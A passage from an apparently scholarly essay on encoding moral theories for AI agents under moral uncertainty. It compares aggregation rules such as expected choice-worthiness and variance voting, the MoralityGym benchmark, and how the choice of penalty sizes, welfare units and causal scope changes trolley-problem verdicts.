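Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism in terms of dominant subsets. A subset of theories is dominant if it alone gives the same ranking as all the theories together, while the remaining theories alone would give a different one. Dominance is sometimes reasonable, as when a theory with little credence breaks the tie between two theories that have equal credence and disagree symmetrically. An aggregation rule is fanatical at level $q$ only if, for any theories and any set of actions, it is possible to add further theories with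 a total credence of at most $q$ that form a dominant subset. A rule that is fanatical at every level between 0 and 0.5 is "Pascalian", after Pascal's Wager.

They prove results for four rules:

- Expected choice-worthiness is Pascalian. For any credence above zero, a theory dominates if the smallest gap between its scores is large enough.
- Maximin picks the option whose worst score on any theory is least bad. It is Pascalian too, since it ignores credences altogether.
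- The trimmed mean drops the theories with the lowest and highest scores for each option, up to a set share of credence at each end, and then averages the rest. It is fanatical only at levels above that share.
- The highest median picks the option with the best credence-weighted median score. It is not fanatical at any level.

With either the median or a 10% trim, the robot disregards deontology and enters the left room. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the median: if one theory has more than half of the credence, the others make no difference, however high the stakes are according to them. In the double trolley problem, with 55% credence in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology, each option's median score is its utilitarian score, so the agent would push the man however large the penalty. A 10% trim would remove neither theory, so the verdict would be the same as under expected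 choice-worthiness. Szabo and colleagues tentatively favour a moderate amount of trimming.

The theorems are general, but the robot example depends heavily on its encoding. Dividing both deontological scores by 100 would send the robot to the left room. Szabo and colleagues describe these scores as a numerical proxy for the force of the obligations. They assume that the theories' scores are already in a common unit, which rules out further normalization, and they argue that extreme scores reflect real moral views. They cite the prohibition on torture in international law, which no consequences can override. That example supports using a large number, but nothing in the description of the robot's duty shows that the number should be 10,000 rather than 100.

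A finite penalty also fails to express an absolute obligation, because large enough competing considerations will always outweigh it. Szabo and colleagues say their numbers draw on threshold deontology, a view on which obligations are very strong but not absolute. In their example, the utilitarian gap between the rooms is 1 point, and the robot would go left if it were above about 91. Suppose a trolley agent has 1% credence in deontology, with a penalty of 4,000 for pushing the man, and can only push him or do nothing. It will push him once there are 42 people on the track. Even an agent certain of deontology would push one man to avoid 4,001 separate acts of switching.

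Writing the penalty as minus infinity removes the threshold but creates other problems. Any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so even the slightest credence in deontology rules out the push. If every option breaks some absolute prohibition, they all score minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing. Variance voting cannot use such scores, because their mean and standard deviation are not finite.

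### Prohibitions under variance voting

Szabo and colleagues do not examine variance voting, but it is not fanatical in their sense. When there are two options, normalization gives one a score of 1 and the other −1 under every theory that distinguishes them, whatever the theory's original numbers. If we start with one theory and add others that hold less than half of the credence in total, the added theories cannot reverse the first theory's verdict, so they cannot dominate.

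With more than two options, a huge penalty also concentrates nearly all of deontology's influence on opposing the push, leaving almost none to oppose the switch. This happens because the rule divides deontology's scores by their standard deviation, which grows almost in proportion to $p$ as $p$ increases. When the penalty rises from 4 to 4,000, the gap between pushing and switching, measured in standard deviations, rises only from 1.76 to 2.12, while the gap between switching and doing nothing falls from 0.59 to 0.0005.

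This explains the last column of the table. An encoder who raises the penalty for pushing to make the agent stricter makes it far more willing to commit the lesser wrong of switching the trolley onto two people. An agent with 80% credence in deontology does nothing when the penalty is 4, but switches once it passes about 5.2, even though switching has the same value as before under each theory. At a penalty of 4,000, even an agent with 99.9% credence in deontology switches. The prohibition on pushing becomes only slightly more effective. The agent used to push the man when its credence in utilitarianism was above 75%, and now does so above 78%. No penalty, however large, raises this threshold further.

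A defender of variance voting could reply that this is how equal influence should work. If a theory treats pushing as 4,000 times as bad as switching, then switching is trivial by that theory's standards, and the theory isn't treated unfairly when the agent switches. This reply is sound if the number is meant literally, but it fails if the number stands in for "never". A deontologist can think that nobody should ever push the man and also that switching is a serious wrong, and no finite pair of penalties expresses both judgments.

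### Lexical priority

One alternative is to rank the two considerations instead of weighing them. A value has lexical priority over another if no amount of the lower value can outweigh any loss of the higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only if the first letters are the same. A deontologist could compare options first by whether they involve pushing someone and, only if they tie, by how bad they are in other respects. Neither switching nor doing nothing involves pushing anyone, so the second comparison decides between them.

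Such a theory does not fit the cardinal scores that Ecoffet and Lehman use. With penalties of 4,000 for pushing and 1 for switching, switching for certain is as bad as a one-in-4,000 chance of pushing. Under lexical priority, any chance of pushing is worse than switching. That violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which requires some probability at which the two are equally bad. An encoder could use only deontology's ranking of the options and aggregate with the Borda count, but with credences of 55% and 45% the agent would still push the man.

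Lexical priority also needs a defined scope. If the ban on pushing takes priority only over other deontological considerations, the agent still needs some way to weigh deontology against utilitarianism. If it takes priority over everything, any nonzero credence in deontology is enough to block the push, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, offer a way to approximate lexical priority with ordinary weights. MoralityGym is a set of 98 small grid-world environments based on the trolley problem, for training and grading reinforcement-learning agents. A designer lists moral norms in strict order of priority, which Rosen and colleagues call a morality chain. The agent's behaviour receives a score $M_i$ from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the overall grade is a weighted average:

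$$\mathcal{M}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i M_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},\qquad w_n=1,\qquad w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1+\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_j\right)$$

Norm 1 has the highest priority and norm $n$ the lowest. The resolution $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers significant. The weights ensure that an improvement of that size on one norm outweighs perfect scores on all lower-priority norms.

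With two norms and a resolution of 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. The top weight would rise to 20,200 with three norms and exceed 20 billion with six.

The 200-to-1 weights come from an environment in which the trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it to a side track, where it kills three, or push one person in front of it. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as pushing. The other prohibits harm in general, in proportion to the number of deaths out of five. Applying the formula to the three options gives these grades, which are not figures from the paper:

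| Option | Deaths | Grade with personal harm ranked first | Grade with total harm ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |
| Switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

With personal harm first, saving two lives by switching raises the grade by only 0.002. That is enough to decide the verdict here, because the highest grade wins and there is no other theory to weigh. If these grades were used as one theory's scores in a mixture, variance voting would shrink the 0.002 difference to almost nothing, as it does to small differences when a theory includes a very large finite penalty.

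The approximation also breaks down for small reductions in the chance of pushing. Reducing that chance by one percentage point is worth 2 points before averaging, and a perfect score on the other norm is worth 1, so saving enough lives can outweigh any reduction smaller than half a percentage point. In practice this hardly shows, because Rosen and colleagues estimate each score from 100 episodes by default, and the measured frequency of pushing therefore changes in steps of one percentage point.

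MoralityGym also supplies a moral cost, a penalty for use in training that depends on the kind of norm broken. For norms about amounts of harm, the penalty is proportional to the harm, so harming three people out of a possible five brings three fifths of the norm's full weight. For norms about events, such as "do not push", the penalty is the full weight the first time the agent breaks the norm in an episode and nothing after that. An agent that has already pushed one person therefore receives no further penalty under that norm for pushing another. Many deontologists would object, since they think the agent wrongs each victim separately.

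Rosen and colleagues trained agents with several standard algorithms and compared them with an agent acting at random. One agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, and received only the task reward for reaching a goal quickly and unharmed. A "shaped" version subtracted a multiple of the moral cost from that reward. Two others, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), sought the highest task reward while keeping the moral cost under a limit. Three of the fourteen published comparisons show the range of results:

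| Environment and top-ranked norm | Random | PPO, task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch; avoid personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push or switch; minimize people harmed | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

The shaped agent had the highest grade in all fourteen, with grades from 0.786 to 0.996. The agent trained on task reward alone did worse than random in twelve.

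The random agent's score of 0.955 shows how much the weights affect the grade. An agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone, and avoiding that one act earns most of the available marks, so a high grade may reflect inactivity more than moral judgment. Random behaviour in the same self-sacrifice environment scored 0.797 when Rosen and colleagues ranked minimizing harm to people first. A random agent learns nothing from the norms, so the difference comes from how the designer ranked them.

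MoralityGym measures how well an agent follows a ranking of norms chosen by the designer. It assigns no credences to rival theories and does not combine their verdicts. One of its chains places a deontological norm against personal harm above a utilitarian norm about total harm. This settles in advance a question that a morally uncertain agent is undecided about. Rosen and colleagues note that a strict order cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two conflicting norms have equal force.

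### Experiments that vary a moral penalty

Nobody seems to have trained agents on a mixture of moral theories at a series of different penalty ratios. Ecoffet and Lehman came closest with "altered deontology", which swaps the two penalties in the double trolley problem, so that pushing costs 1 and switching costs 4. They did not consider it a plausible moral theory, but used it to train the voting programs for Nash voting. During training, each program's opponent could be utilitarianism, ordinary deontology or the altered version, and the program had no information about which it was. In the test, utilitarianism always faced ordinary deontology. Agents trained this way sometimes chose the switch, which almost never happens otherwise under Nash voting. The experiment shows that uncertainty about an opponent's scores can make compromise possible, but it does not measure the direct effect of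 the altered penalties on a verdict.

Other work uses social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on repeated versions of this game and two others. Their deontological agent receives a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule "do not defect against someone who has just cooperated". They chose 5, which is close to the highest payoff in any of the games, to send a strong signal.

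The size of that penalty does not affect which behaviour is best for the agent. The agent's only possible rewards are −5 and 0, so replacing −5 with −50 would multiply every reward by ten. The penalty's size relative to the games' payoffs would matter only if the agent also received those payoffs.

In the appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), Tennant and colleagues vary the weights on two moral rewards in an agent that values both equality and kindness. They report that the agent let selfish opponents exploit it until equality had more than 80% of the weight, after which it behaved much like an agent that cared only about equality. With equal weights, it behaved like the purely kind agent, so an even split did not produce anything like an even compromise. The appendix's other analyses vary things such as how much the agents explore, but not the deontological penalty.

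A later experiment, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), did combine a deontological penalty with other rewards. It fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, the model received its payoff from the game, minus 3 points if it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. Defecting gains exactly 1 point in any single round, whatever the opponent does. Looking only one round ahead, any penalty above 1, whether 3 or 30, therefore makes cooperating with such an opponent the better choice, while a penalty of 0.5 would leave defection profitable. With the penalty of 3, the model learned to avoid defecting against cooperators.

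Tennant and colleagues tried penalties of 6, 15 and 100 for answers in the wrong format and game payoffs of up to 4 or up to 100 before choosing the most stable combination, but they list no alternative values for the moral penalty. The final version deducted 6 points for an answer in the wrong format, twice the penalty for betraying a cooperator. This ratio reflects the needs of training, not a moral view. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses the same form of penalty in populations of sixteen agents that choose their own partners. It adds a "malicious" agent, for which the deontological agent's penalty becomes a reward.

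Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, varied the size of a moral penalty directly, though theirs represents guilt and not a deontological rule. Two agents took turns deciding for both of them between a safe payoff and a lottery with even odds. If the agent chose the lottery and its partner did badly, the agent lost a number of points equal to the partner's shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. With typical lotteries in the experiment, a weight of 1 costs the deciding agent about 7.5 points on average, so the lottery has to beat the safe payoff by roughly that much to be worthwhile. The share of safe choices rose with the weight:

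| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 added 5 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 added 25. When a penalty is weighed against a range of payoffs, its effect depends on how many choices are close enough for the penalty to change them.

Mehta and Shah derived the weight of 1.118 from data on forty people who made similar choices and rated their happiness. People who made the choice themselves tended to feel worse about a partner's bad result than people whose partner had chosen, and the weight is the size of that difference. Agents trained with this weight came closest to the human rate of 48% safe choices. This is weak evidence for the method, because the estimate was not statistically significant and its standard error was 7.39, several times the estimate. Mehta and Shah also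 trained each version with only one random seed, so the small difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be chance. The much larger difference between 0.5 and 1 is better evidence that the size of a moral penalty, which designers usually set by hand, can change a trained agent's behavior.

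## The unit in which welfare is counted

Utilitarianism is a theory about well-being, but the utilitarian scores in the trolley encoding count the people harmed, which is only one way to measure how much well-being people lose. These scores may still look less arbitrary than deontology's penalties, because the number 4 does not come from the doctrine of double effect.

An encoder can change either the size of the unit in such a count or the quantity being counted. Counting thousandths of a person instead of whole people changes only the size of the unit and multiplies every score by 1,000. As with Ecoffet and Lehman's boosted deontology, this can change the verdict under expected choice-worthiness but not under variance voting. Counting the years of life that people lose changes the quantity. Variance voting can cancel that change if everyone affected would lose the same number of years,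 because the two counts are then proportional, but it can't in general.

The table applies five ways of counting to the double trolley problem, with five people on the main track and credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology. Deontology's scores stay at −4, −1 and 0. The life-years count assumes that the pushed man had 5 years left to live, the two people on the side track 40 each and the five on the main track 8 each. The verdicts are new calculations from the published formulas, not results from Ecoffet and Lehman's paper.

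| What the utilitarian score counts | Push | Switch | Do nothing | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | −1 | −2 | −5 | Switch | Switch |
| Thousandths of a person | −1,000 | −2,000 | −5,000 | Push | Switch |
| Share of the worst case | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1 | Do nothing | Switch |
| Share of the worst case, capped at half | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | Do nothing | Push |
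| Life-years lost | −5 | −80 | −40 | Push | Do nothing |

Counting welfare in people, thousandths of a person or uncapped shares gives numbers that are proportional to one another, so variance voting selects the switch in all three cases. Expected choice-worthiness gives a different verdict for each. Capping the shares or counting life-years changes the verdict under variance voting too.

The cap treats all outcomes beyond a limit as equally bad. Here it shrinks the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing from three people to the equivalent of half a person. The gap between pushing and switching then receives more of utilitarianism's influence, so the agent pushes the man.

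Systems can include caps for reasons unrelated to ethics. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent to choose between staying on course and swerving when a collision is unavoidable. To keep training stable, they standardize the reward that the agent learns from human judgments and then clip it to between −3 and 3. Standardizing removes the effect of the unit's size, but clipping erases any difference between outcomes beyond the same limit. Their system also has an optional utilitarian penalty, proportional to the number of pedestrians hit. The penalty leaves the size of its unit open, but because it counts only pedestrians hit, a pedestrian with a broken leg counts as much as one who dies, and the car's passengers don't count at all.

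### Lives and life-years

The life-years scores of −5, −80 and −40 have a mean of −41.67 and a standard deviation of 30.64. Variance voting then gives:

| Option | Utilitarianism, normalized | Deontology, normalized | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.20 | −1.37 | 0.04 |
| Switch | −1.25 | 0.39 | −0.51 |
| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Switching, which won when utilitarianism counted lives, now comes last. It loses more life-years than doing nothing, and deontology also ranks it below doing nothing, so no rule with the Pareto property can select it, whatever the agent's credences. Under variance voting, the agent does nothing unless its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 67%, in which case it pushes the man.

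These ages are extreme, but smaller differences also matter. With the pushed man at 5 years and the main track at 40 in total, the agent's choice depends on the total for the two people on the side track, even though the number of people stays the same. The agent switches if that total is less than about 26 years, pushes the man if it is between 26 and 46, and does nothing if it is higher.

*Ethical Implications of Social Internet of Vehicles Systems* (2018) recommends that vehicles facing such dilemmas consider disability-adjusted life-years as well as the number of lives. This measure, which the World Health Organization uses, is the sum of years lost to early death and years lost to disability. The paper cites a virtual-reality driving experiment in which some participants hit adults instead of children partly because they thought the adults were less likely to die. A head count cannot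 reflect that reason because it scores a collision the same whether or not the victim survives.

### Injuries and deaths

Once a score covers both injuries and deaths, the encoder needs an exchange rate between them. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defines an exchange rate as a principle that specifies when a quantity of one valued thing is worth more than, less than or as much as a quantity of another. The scores that Kolker and colleagues criticize, −10 for an injury and −100 for a death, set the rate at ten injuries to one death. In their main example, about a diabetic who may steal a neighbour's insulin, a death scores only −10. The difference is harmless because the utilitarian score in that example counts only deaths, so −100 would rank the options the same way.

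When a case involves both deaths and injuries, the verdict can depend on how many injuries are counted as equal to one death. Suppose that pushing the man kills him, switching kills the two people on the side track, and doing nothing kills two people on the main track and injures three. If an injury is $e$ times as bad as a death, the utilitarian scores are −1 for pushing, −2 for switching and $-(2+3e)$ for doing nothing. Under variance voting, with the same credences as before, the agent pushes the man if $e$ is below about 0.23 and switches if it is above. Under expected choice-worthiness, the agent does nothing if $e$ is below about 0.27 and switches if it is above. If ten injuries are as bad as one death, the agent therefore pushes the man under variance voting and does nothing under expected choice-worthiness.

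Governments publish rates of this kind. The US regulator of trucks and buses uses the following fractions of the value of preventing a death, set out in the *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025*:

| Injury | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.047 |
| Serious | 0.105 |
| Severe | 0.266 |
| Critical | 0.593 |

Variance voting would favor pushing the man if the three people on the main track had "serious" injuries, and switching the trolley if they had "severe" ones.

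Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2011) uses the same fractions. The department raised the value of preventing one death from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, to reflect changes in prices and real incomes. This made the unit 56% larger without changing how injuries compare with deaths. The increase cannot affect which of two safety measures prevents more harm on this scale, but it can affect whether either is worth its cost in dollars. Similarly, the size of one theory's unit can affect expected choice-worthiness.

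Some philosophers doubt that any fixed rate is acceptable. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if harms add up and a headache counts at all, enough headaches outweigh a death. Norcross points out that people also accept tiny risks of death to cure headaches. If five million people each drive to buy headache tablets, at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, about five of them will die, yet the trips seem reasonable.

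Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero but exaggerate unfamiliar risks of the same size, such as a leak of poisonous gas. They propose weighting each probability before adding up the harms. They also suggest a fixed extra penalty when a policy harms an identified person or group much more than the average person. Their method explains the judgments better than plain addition does, but the encoder has to choose more numbers. Beckers and colleagues accept that a policy-maker would have to decide how far to follow people's actual attitudes to risk.

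An encoder could instead work backwards from verdicts. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) describes a utilitarian driving rule that multiplies the expected harm to each road user by a weight. It suggests setting the weights by choosing standard cases, deciding the desired verdict in each, and searching for weights that produce those verdicts. This at least makes the moral judgments visible. But several sets of weights may fit the chosen cases and give different verdicts in others, and the fit is not independent evidence that the chosen verdicts were right.

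### The two-envelope problem

Uncertainty about which exchange rate to use creates a further difficulty, called the two-envelope problem after a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and a person picks one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half or twice as much, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, and swapping looks profitable. After the swap, swapping back looks profitable for the same reason. The mistake is to treat the amount in hand as the same in both cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping gains or loses $10 with equal probability.

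Brian Tomasik describes a moral version in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants a temporary pain. On one view every animal counts equally, so helping the elephants is twice as good. On another view an animal counts in proportion to its neurons. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many as a human, which makes helping the elephants half as good. Give each view 50% credence, and fix the value of helping the human at 1. Helping the elephants is then worth

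$$0.5\times 2+0.5\times 0.5=1.25$$

But if helping the elephants has the fixed value of 1, helping the human is worth 1.25 by the same calculation.

Changing the fixed point halves every score on the equal-weight view and doubles every score on the neuron view. Each view still recommends the same thing, but the ranking by expected choice-worthiness reverses. The effect can be large. If a chicken matters either two thirds or one tenth as much as a human, with equal probability, then with the human as the fixed point a chicken is worth 0.38 of a human on average. With the chicken as the fixed point, a human is worth 5.75 chickens on average, so a chicken is worth only 0.17 of a human.

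Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose that someone cares only about pleasure, measures it by a specified kind of brain activity, and knows that a human has 1 unit. If two elephants are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2 units between them, they take priority over the human, because their average is 1.25. Averaging is correct here because the unit means the same thing in both cases. When the uncertainty is about how much an animal's brain size matters morally, Tomasik thinks that no fact makes a unit on one view equal to a unit on the other.

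Normalization avoids the contradiction. In the elephant case, variance voting produces a tie because the views have equal credence and opposite preferences. Equalizing the range from worst to best outcome, which Tomasik calls the "zero-one rule", also produces a tie. Tomasik rejects that rule as a general solution because it would probably lead someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters or all animals' welfare does to act selfishly. Improving one life by a given share of its possible range is far easier than improving all animal lives by the same share.

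Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which factions representing different views bargain and divide resources. This suits a charity budget better than a decision about a single trolley, which can't be divided.

Another option is to average the ratios geometrically. The square root of 2 × 0.5 is 1, so the elephants and the human come out equal from either starting point. However, a geometric average falls to zero if any view with positive credence, however small, gives an animal no weight.

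To estimate how much welfare different farmed species are capable of, the research organization Rethink Priorities had to choose a fixed point, and it gave humans a value of 1 under every hypothesis. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) defends this choice by arguing that the project assumes a single moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. Neuron counts and behaviour serve as evidence of how strongly animals feel, so the uncertainty is mostly factual. People also know from their own experience how bad pain is, and learning how many neurons a chicken has would not change how much a migraine hurts.

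In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a chicken's moral weight would be a poor choice of value to hold fixed. Chickens might have no moral weight, in which case a human's value measured in chickens would be infinite or undefined.

One objection is that an intelligent alien could follow the same method, fix the value of its own experience, and conclude that humans matter more than aliens, while humans conclude the reverse. Defenders reply that each side has evidence from its own experience that the other lacks. This makes the disagreement less strange but does not help anyone who must choose between the two conclusions without favouring either viewpoint.

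Doubt about hedonism is a more serious difficulty. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example with two equally likely possibilities. If hedonism is true, a donation to global health produces 1 unit of value and one to animal welfare produces 500. If it is false, because people's desire to go on living matters too, the figures are 1,000 and 1. Global health wins on average, by 500.5 to 250.5. If the value of global health were fixed at 1 in both cases, animal welfare would seem about 250 times better on average. Shiller's defence works for someone who accepts hedonism, but Shiller acknowledges that many people think hedonism is false.

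St. Jules accepts that the problem also arises within human welfare, since people are unsure how pleasures compare with satisfied preferences. St. Jules would hold the value of each fixed in turn, then combine the results by a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament.

Tarsney looks for a good that the rival theories value in the same way. If one theory values only pleasure and another values pleasure and beauty, a unit of pleasure can serve as the common unit, and the second theory's exchange rate between pleasure and beauty then fixes the value of beauty. Tarsney accepts that this fails if the theories value pleasure for such different reasons that there is no basis for thinking they value it equally.

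The choice of a shared unit can change the verdict in the trolley case. Suppose the agent splits its 55% credence in utilitarianism equally between counting heads and counting life-years, and maximizes expected choice-worthiness. If the two counts are scaled to give equal weight to the death of someone with 40 years left, as on the side track, the agent flips the switch. If they are scaled to give equal weight to the death of someone with 8 years left, as on the main track, it pushes the man. Ecoffet and Lehman recommend merging comparable theories in this way before voting between the rest, so the choice of unit can also change the result of variance voting. When the two utilitarian counts are merged first, variance voting selects the switch by a tiny margin under the first scaling and doing nothing under the second.

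### Better measurement or a different theory

Changing the unit can improve a theory's measurements or replace the theory with another, depending on what the original theory valued. A utilitarian who cares about future well-being may have counted deaths only because nobody knew the victims' ages. When she learns that the pushed man has 5 years left, life-years better measure what she already cared about. A utilitarian who thinks every death is equally bad, whatever the victim's age, can accept the same facts and still count deaths, so an encoder who converts her count to life-years has replaced her theory with a different one.

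A useful test is to ask whether new information or a moral argument would settle the choice between the two counts, though the answer is not always clear. Shiller treats the strength of a chicken's suffering as a fact to estimate, but reports that Tomasik thinks which states count as suffering is partly a moral question.

Even a change of zero point can change which option is better. Beckers and colleagues measure harm as a shortfall from a default level of welfare, and welfare above the default does not offset it. They describe a patient who can take medication and live at half of normal health, or have surgery that restores full health but carries a small risk of death. With full health as the default, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm equal to the risk of death, so surgery is better. If the patient has got used to the medication and half health becomes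 the default, the medication causes no harm and the surgery still causes some expected harm, so the medication is better. If welfare above the default did offset harm, moving the default would only add the same constant to both options, and surgery would be better under either default.

The distinction also affects the credences. If counting life-years is a correction to the head count, it gets all of utilitarianism's 55% credence, and under variance voting the agent does nothing. If it is a rival utilitarian theory, the two theories split the 55%. When each theory votes separately, the agent still switches the trolley as long as the life-years theory has less than about 23% credence. A designer who presents a new theory as a better measurement can therefore change the verdict without deciding how likely that theory is.

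## Which harms are charged to the agent

Whatever unit a utilitarian score uses, it takes in every harm that results from an option. Deontological scores leave some harms out, so the encoder needs a rule for which ones to include. That rule is the theory's causal scope. In cases like the trolley problem it has to settle four questions, and Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for the double trolley problem contain answers to three of them:

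- *Does the agent lose points for harm it causes?* Yes. Switching the trolley onto two people costs 1 point.
- *For harm it allows?* No. Letting the trolley hit five people costs nothing. Philosophers call the difference between causing harm and letting it happen the doing–allowing distinction.
- *More for harm it uses as a means?* Yes. Pushing the man costs 4 points, because the trolley stops only by hitting him, while the harm on the side track is a side effect.
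- *For harm that comes about through somebody else's choice?* The scores give no answer, because nobody else in the case makes a choice.

The trolley results below are again new calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume five people on the main track and credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology, and they measure each theory's spread over the options listed.

### Harm the agent allows

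The view that causing harm is worse than allowing it is consistent with any penalty for allowed harm that is smaller than the penalty for caused harm, including zero. Suppose the encoder deducts a fraction $\alpha$ of a point for each person the agent lets the trolley hit. In the classic trolley problem, with five people on the main track and one on the side track, switching then scores −1 under deontology and doing nothing scores $-5\alpha$. If $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, switching scores higher than doing nothing even under deontology.

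The last two columns show how much credence in utilitarianism the agent needs before it switches.

| $\alpha$ | Deontology: switch | Deontology: do nothing | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | over 20% | over 50% |
| 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | over 11% | over 50% |
| 0.19 | −1 | −0.95 | over 1.2% | over 50% |
| 0.21 | −1 | −1.05 | none | none |
| 1 | −1 | −5 | none | none |

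When $\alpha$ is above 0.2, the two theories agree, so any rule that respects unanimity must switch. Under expected choice-worthiness the agent moves towards that point gradually. Under variance voting it jumps, because with only two options the rule ignores the strength of a theory's preference. An agent with 90% credence in deontology does nothing at 0.19 and switches at 0.21. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents average the spread over games with different numbers of people, so for them the change would be more gradual. At credences of 55% and 45% the agent switches in every row, so a designer who tested only those credences would not see that $\alpha$ matters.

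Any fraction $\alpha$ above zero also turns a strict deontology into one with a threshold. Switching then ranks higher under the theory whenever more than $1/\alpha$ people are on the main track, which means at least 101 people when $\alpha=0.01$.

The verdict in the double trolley problem is much less sensitive to this choice. If the encoder counts allowed harm fully against the agent, deontology's scores become −4 for pushing, −1 for switching and −5 for doing nothing. Variance voting still selects switching, with a total of 0.83 against 0.36 for pushing and −1.20 for doing nothing. Expected choice-worthiness also selects switching, and both rules do so whatever fraction of allowed harm is counted, from 0 to 1. Switching was already ahead, and counting allowed harm lowers the score of doing nothing, which was already behind. The verdict does change when the agent's credence in utilitarianism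 is below 25%. The agent does nothing in that range under the published scores, but switches when allowed harm counts in full, because doing nothing is then the worst option on both theories.

### One act or several victims

The penalty for switching is 1 point whether the trolley hits one person or two, so it applies to the act, not to each person harmed. A rule such as "do not turn a danger onto bystanders" supports this, since the agent breaks it once however many people are hit. A deontologist who thinks that each victim has a separate complaint would deduct a point per person.

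With two people on the side track, charging the deontological penalty per person instead of per act does not change the verdict. The deontology scores are then −4 for pushing, −2 for switching and 0 for doing nothing, and both rules still select switching. With three people on the side track, switching scores −3 on utilitarianism. On deontology it scores −1 if the penalty is per act and −3 if it is per person. Both rules select switching with the per-act penalty and pushing the man with the per-person penalty.

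The 0.2 threshold in the classic problem also depends on this choice, because it was calculated with a separate charge for each of the five people. If letting the trolley run counts as a single failure to rescue, the charge is $\alpha$ instead of $5\alpha$, and deontology still ranks doing nothing higher for every fraction below 1.

### Harm as a means

If pushing carried no greater penalty than switching, switching could never win, because pushing harms fewer people. But the penalty of 4 for pushing can represent either of two principles. Ecoffet and Lehman justify it by the doctrine of double effect, while Rosen and colleagues have a norm against harming someone by a personal act such as a push. The principles agree about the double trolley problem but differ on a variant called the loop, which *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern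 and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses. In the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley spares them only because it hits someone on the side track. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this variant.

Suppose the side track in the double trolley problem is a loop, and the two people on it would stop the trolley. If the penalty of 4 is for using people as a means, it applies to switching as well, and deontology's scores are −4, −4 and 0. Both rules then select pushing the man. If the penalty is for personal force, the scores stay the same and both rules select switching.

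An encoder could use a formal test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner to decide when harm is a means. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had its action not affected that outcome. Someone who pulls the ordinary lever would still pull it if the bystander were going to die anyway, so the bystander's death is a side effect. In the loop case, the person's body stops the trolley. If the trolley were going to hit that person anyway, the five would be safe and there would be no reason to pull the lever, so hitting the person is a means.

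The test compares the action with a list of alternatives, and the answer can depend on which alternatives are listed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. The test also requires the agent's own utility function. This makes it circular for a morally uncertain agent, because the agent's goals depend on the aggregation, which is supposed to use the deontological score as an input.

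### Formal measures of allowed harm

An encoder who wants to replace hand-picked charges with a formula needs more than a definition of causation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that the standard definition allows the lack of an action to be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and does not. By that definition, the agent who leaves the switch alone causes five deaths. Something else has to reduce the charge, and proposals differ on what that should be.

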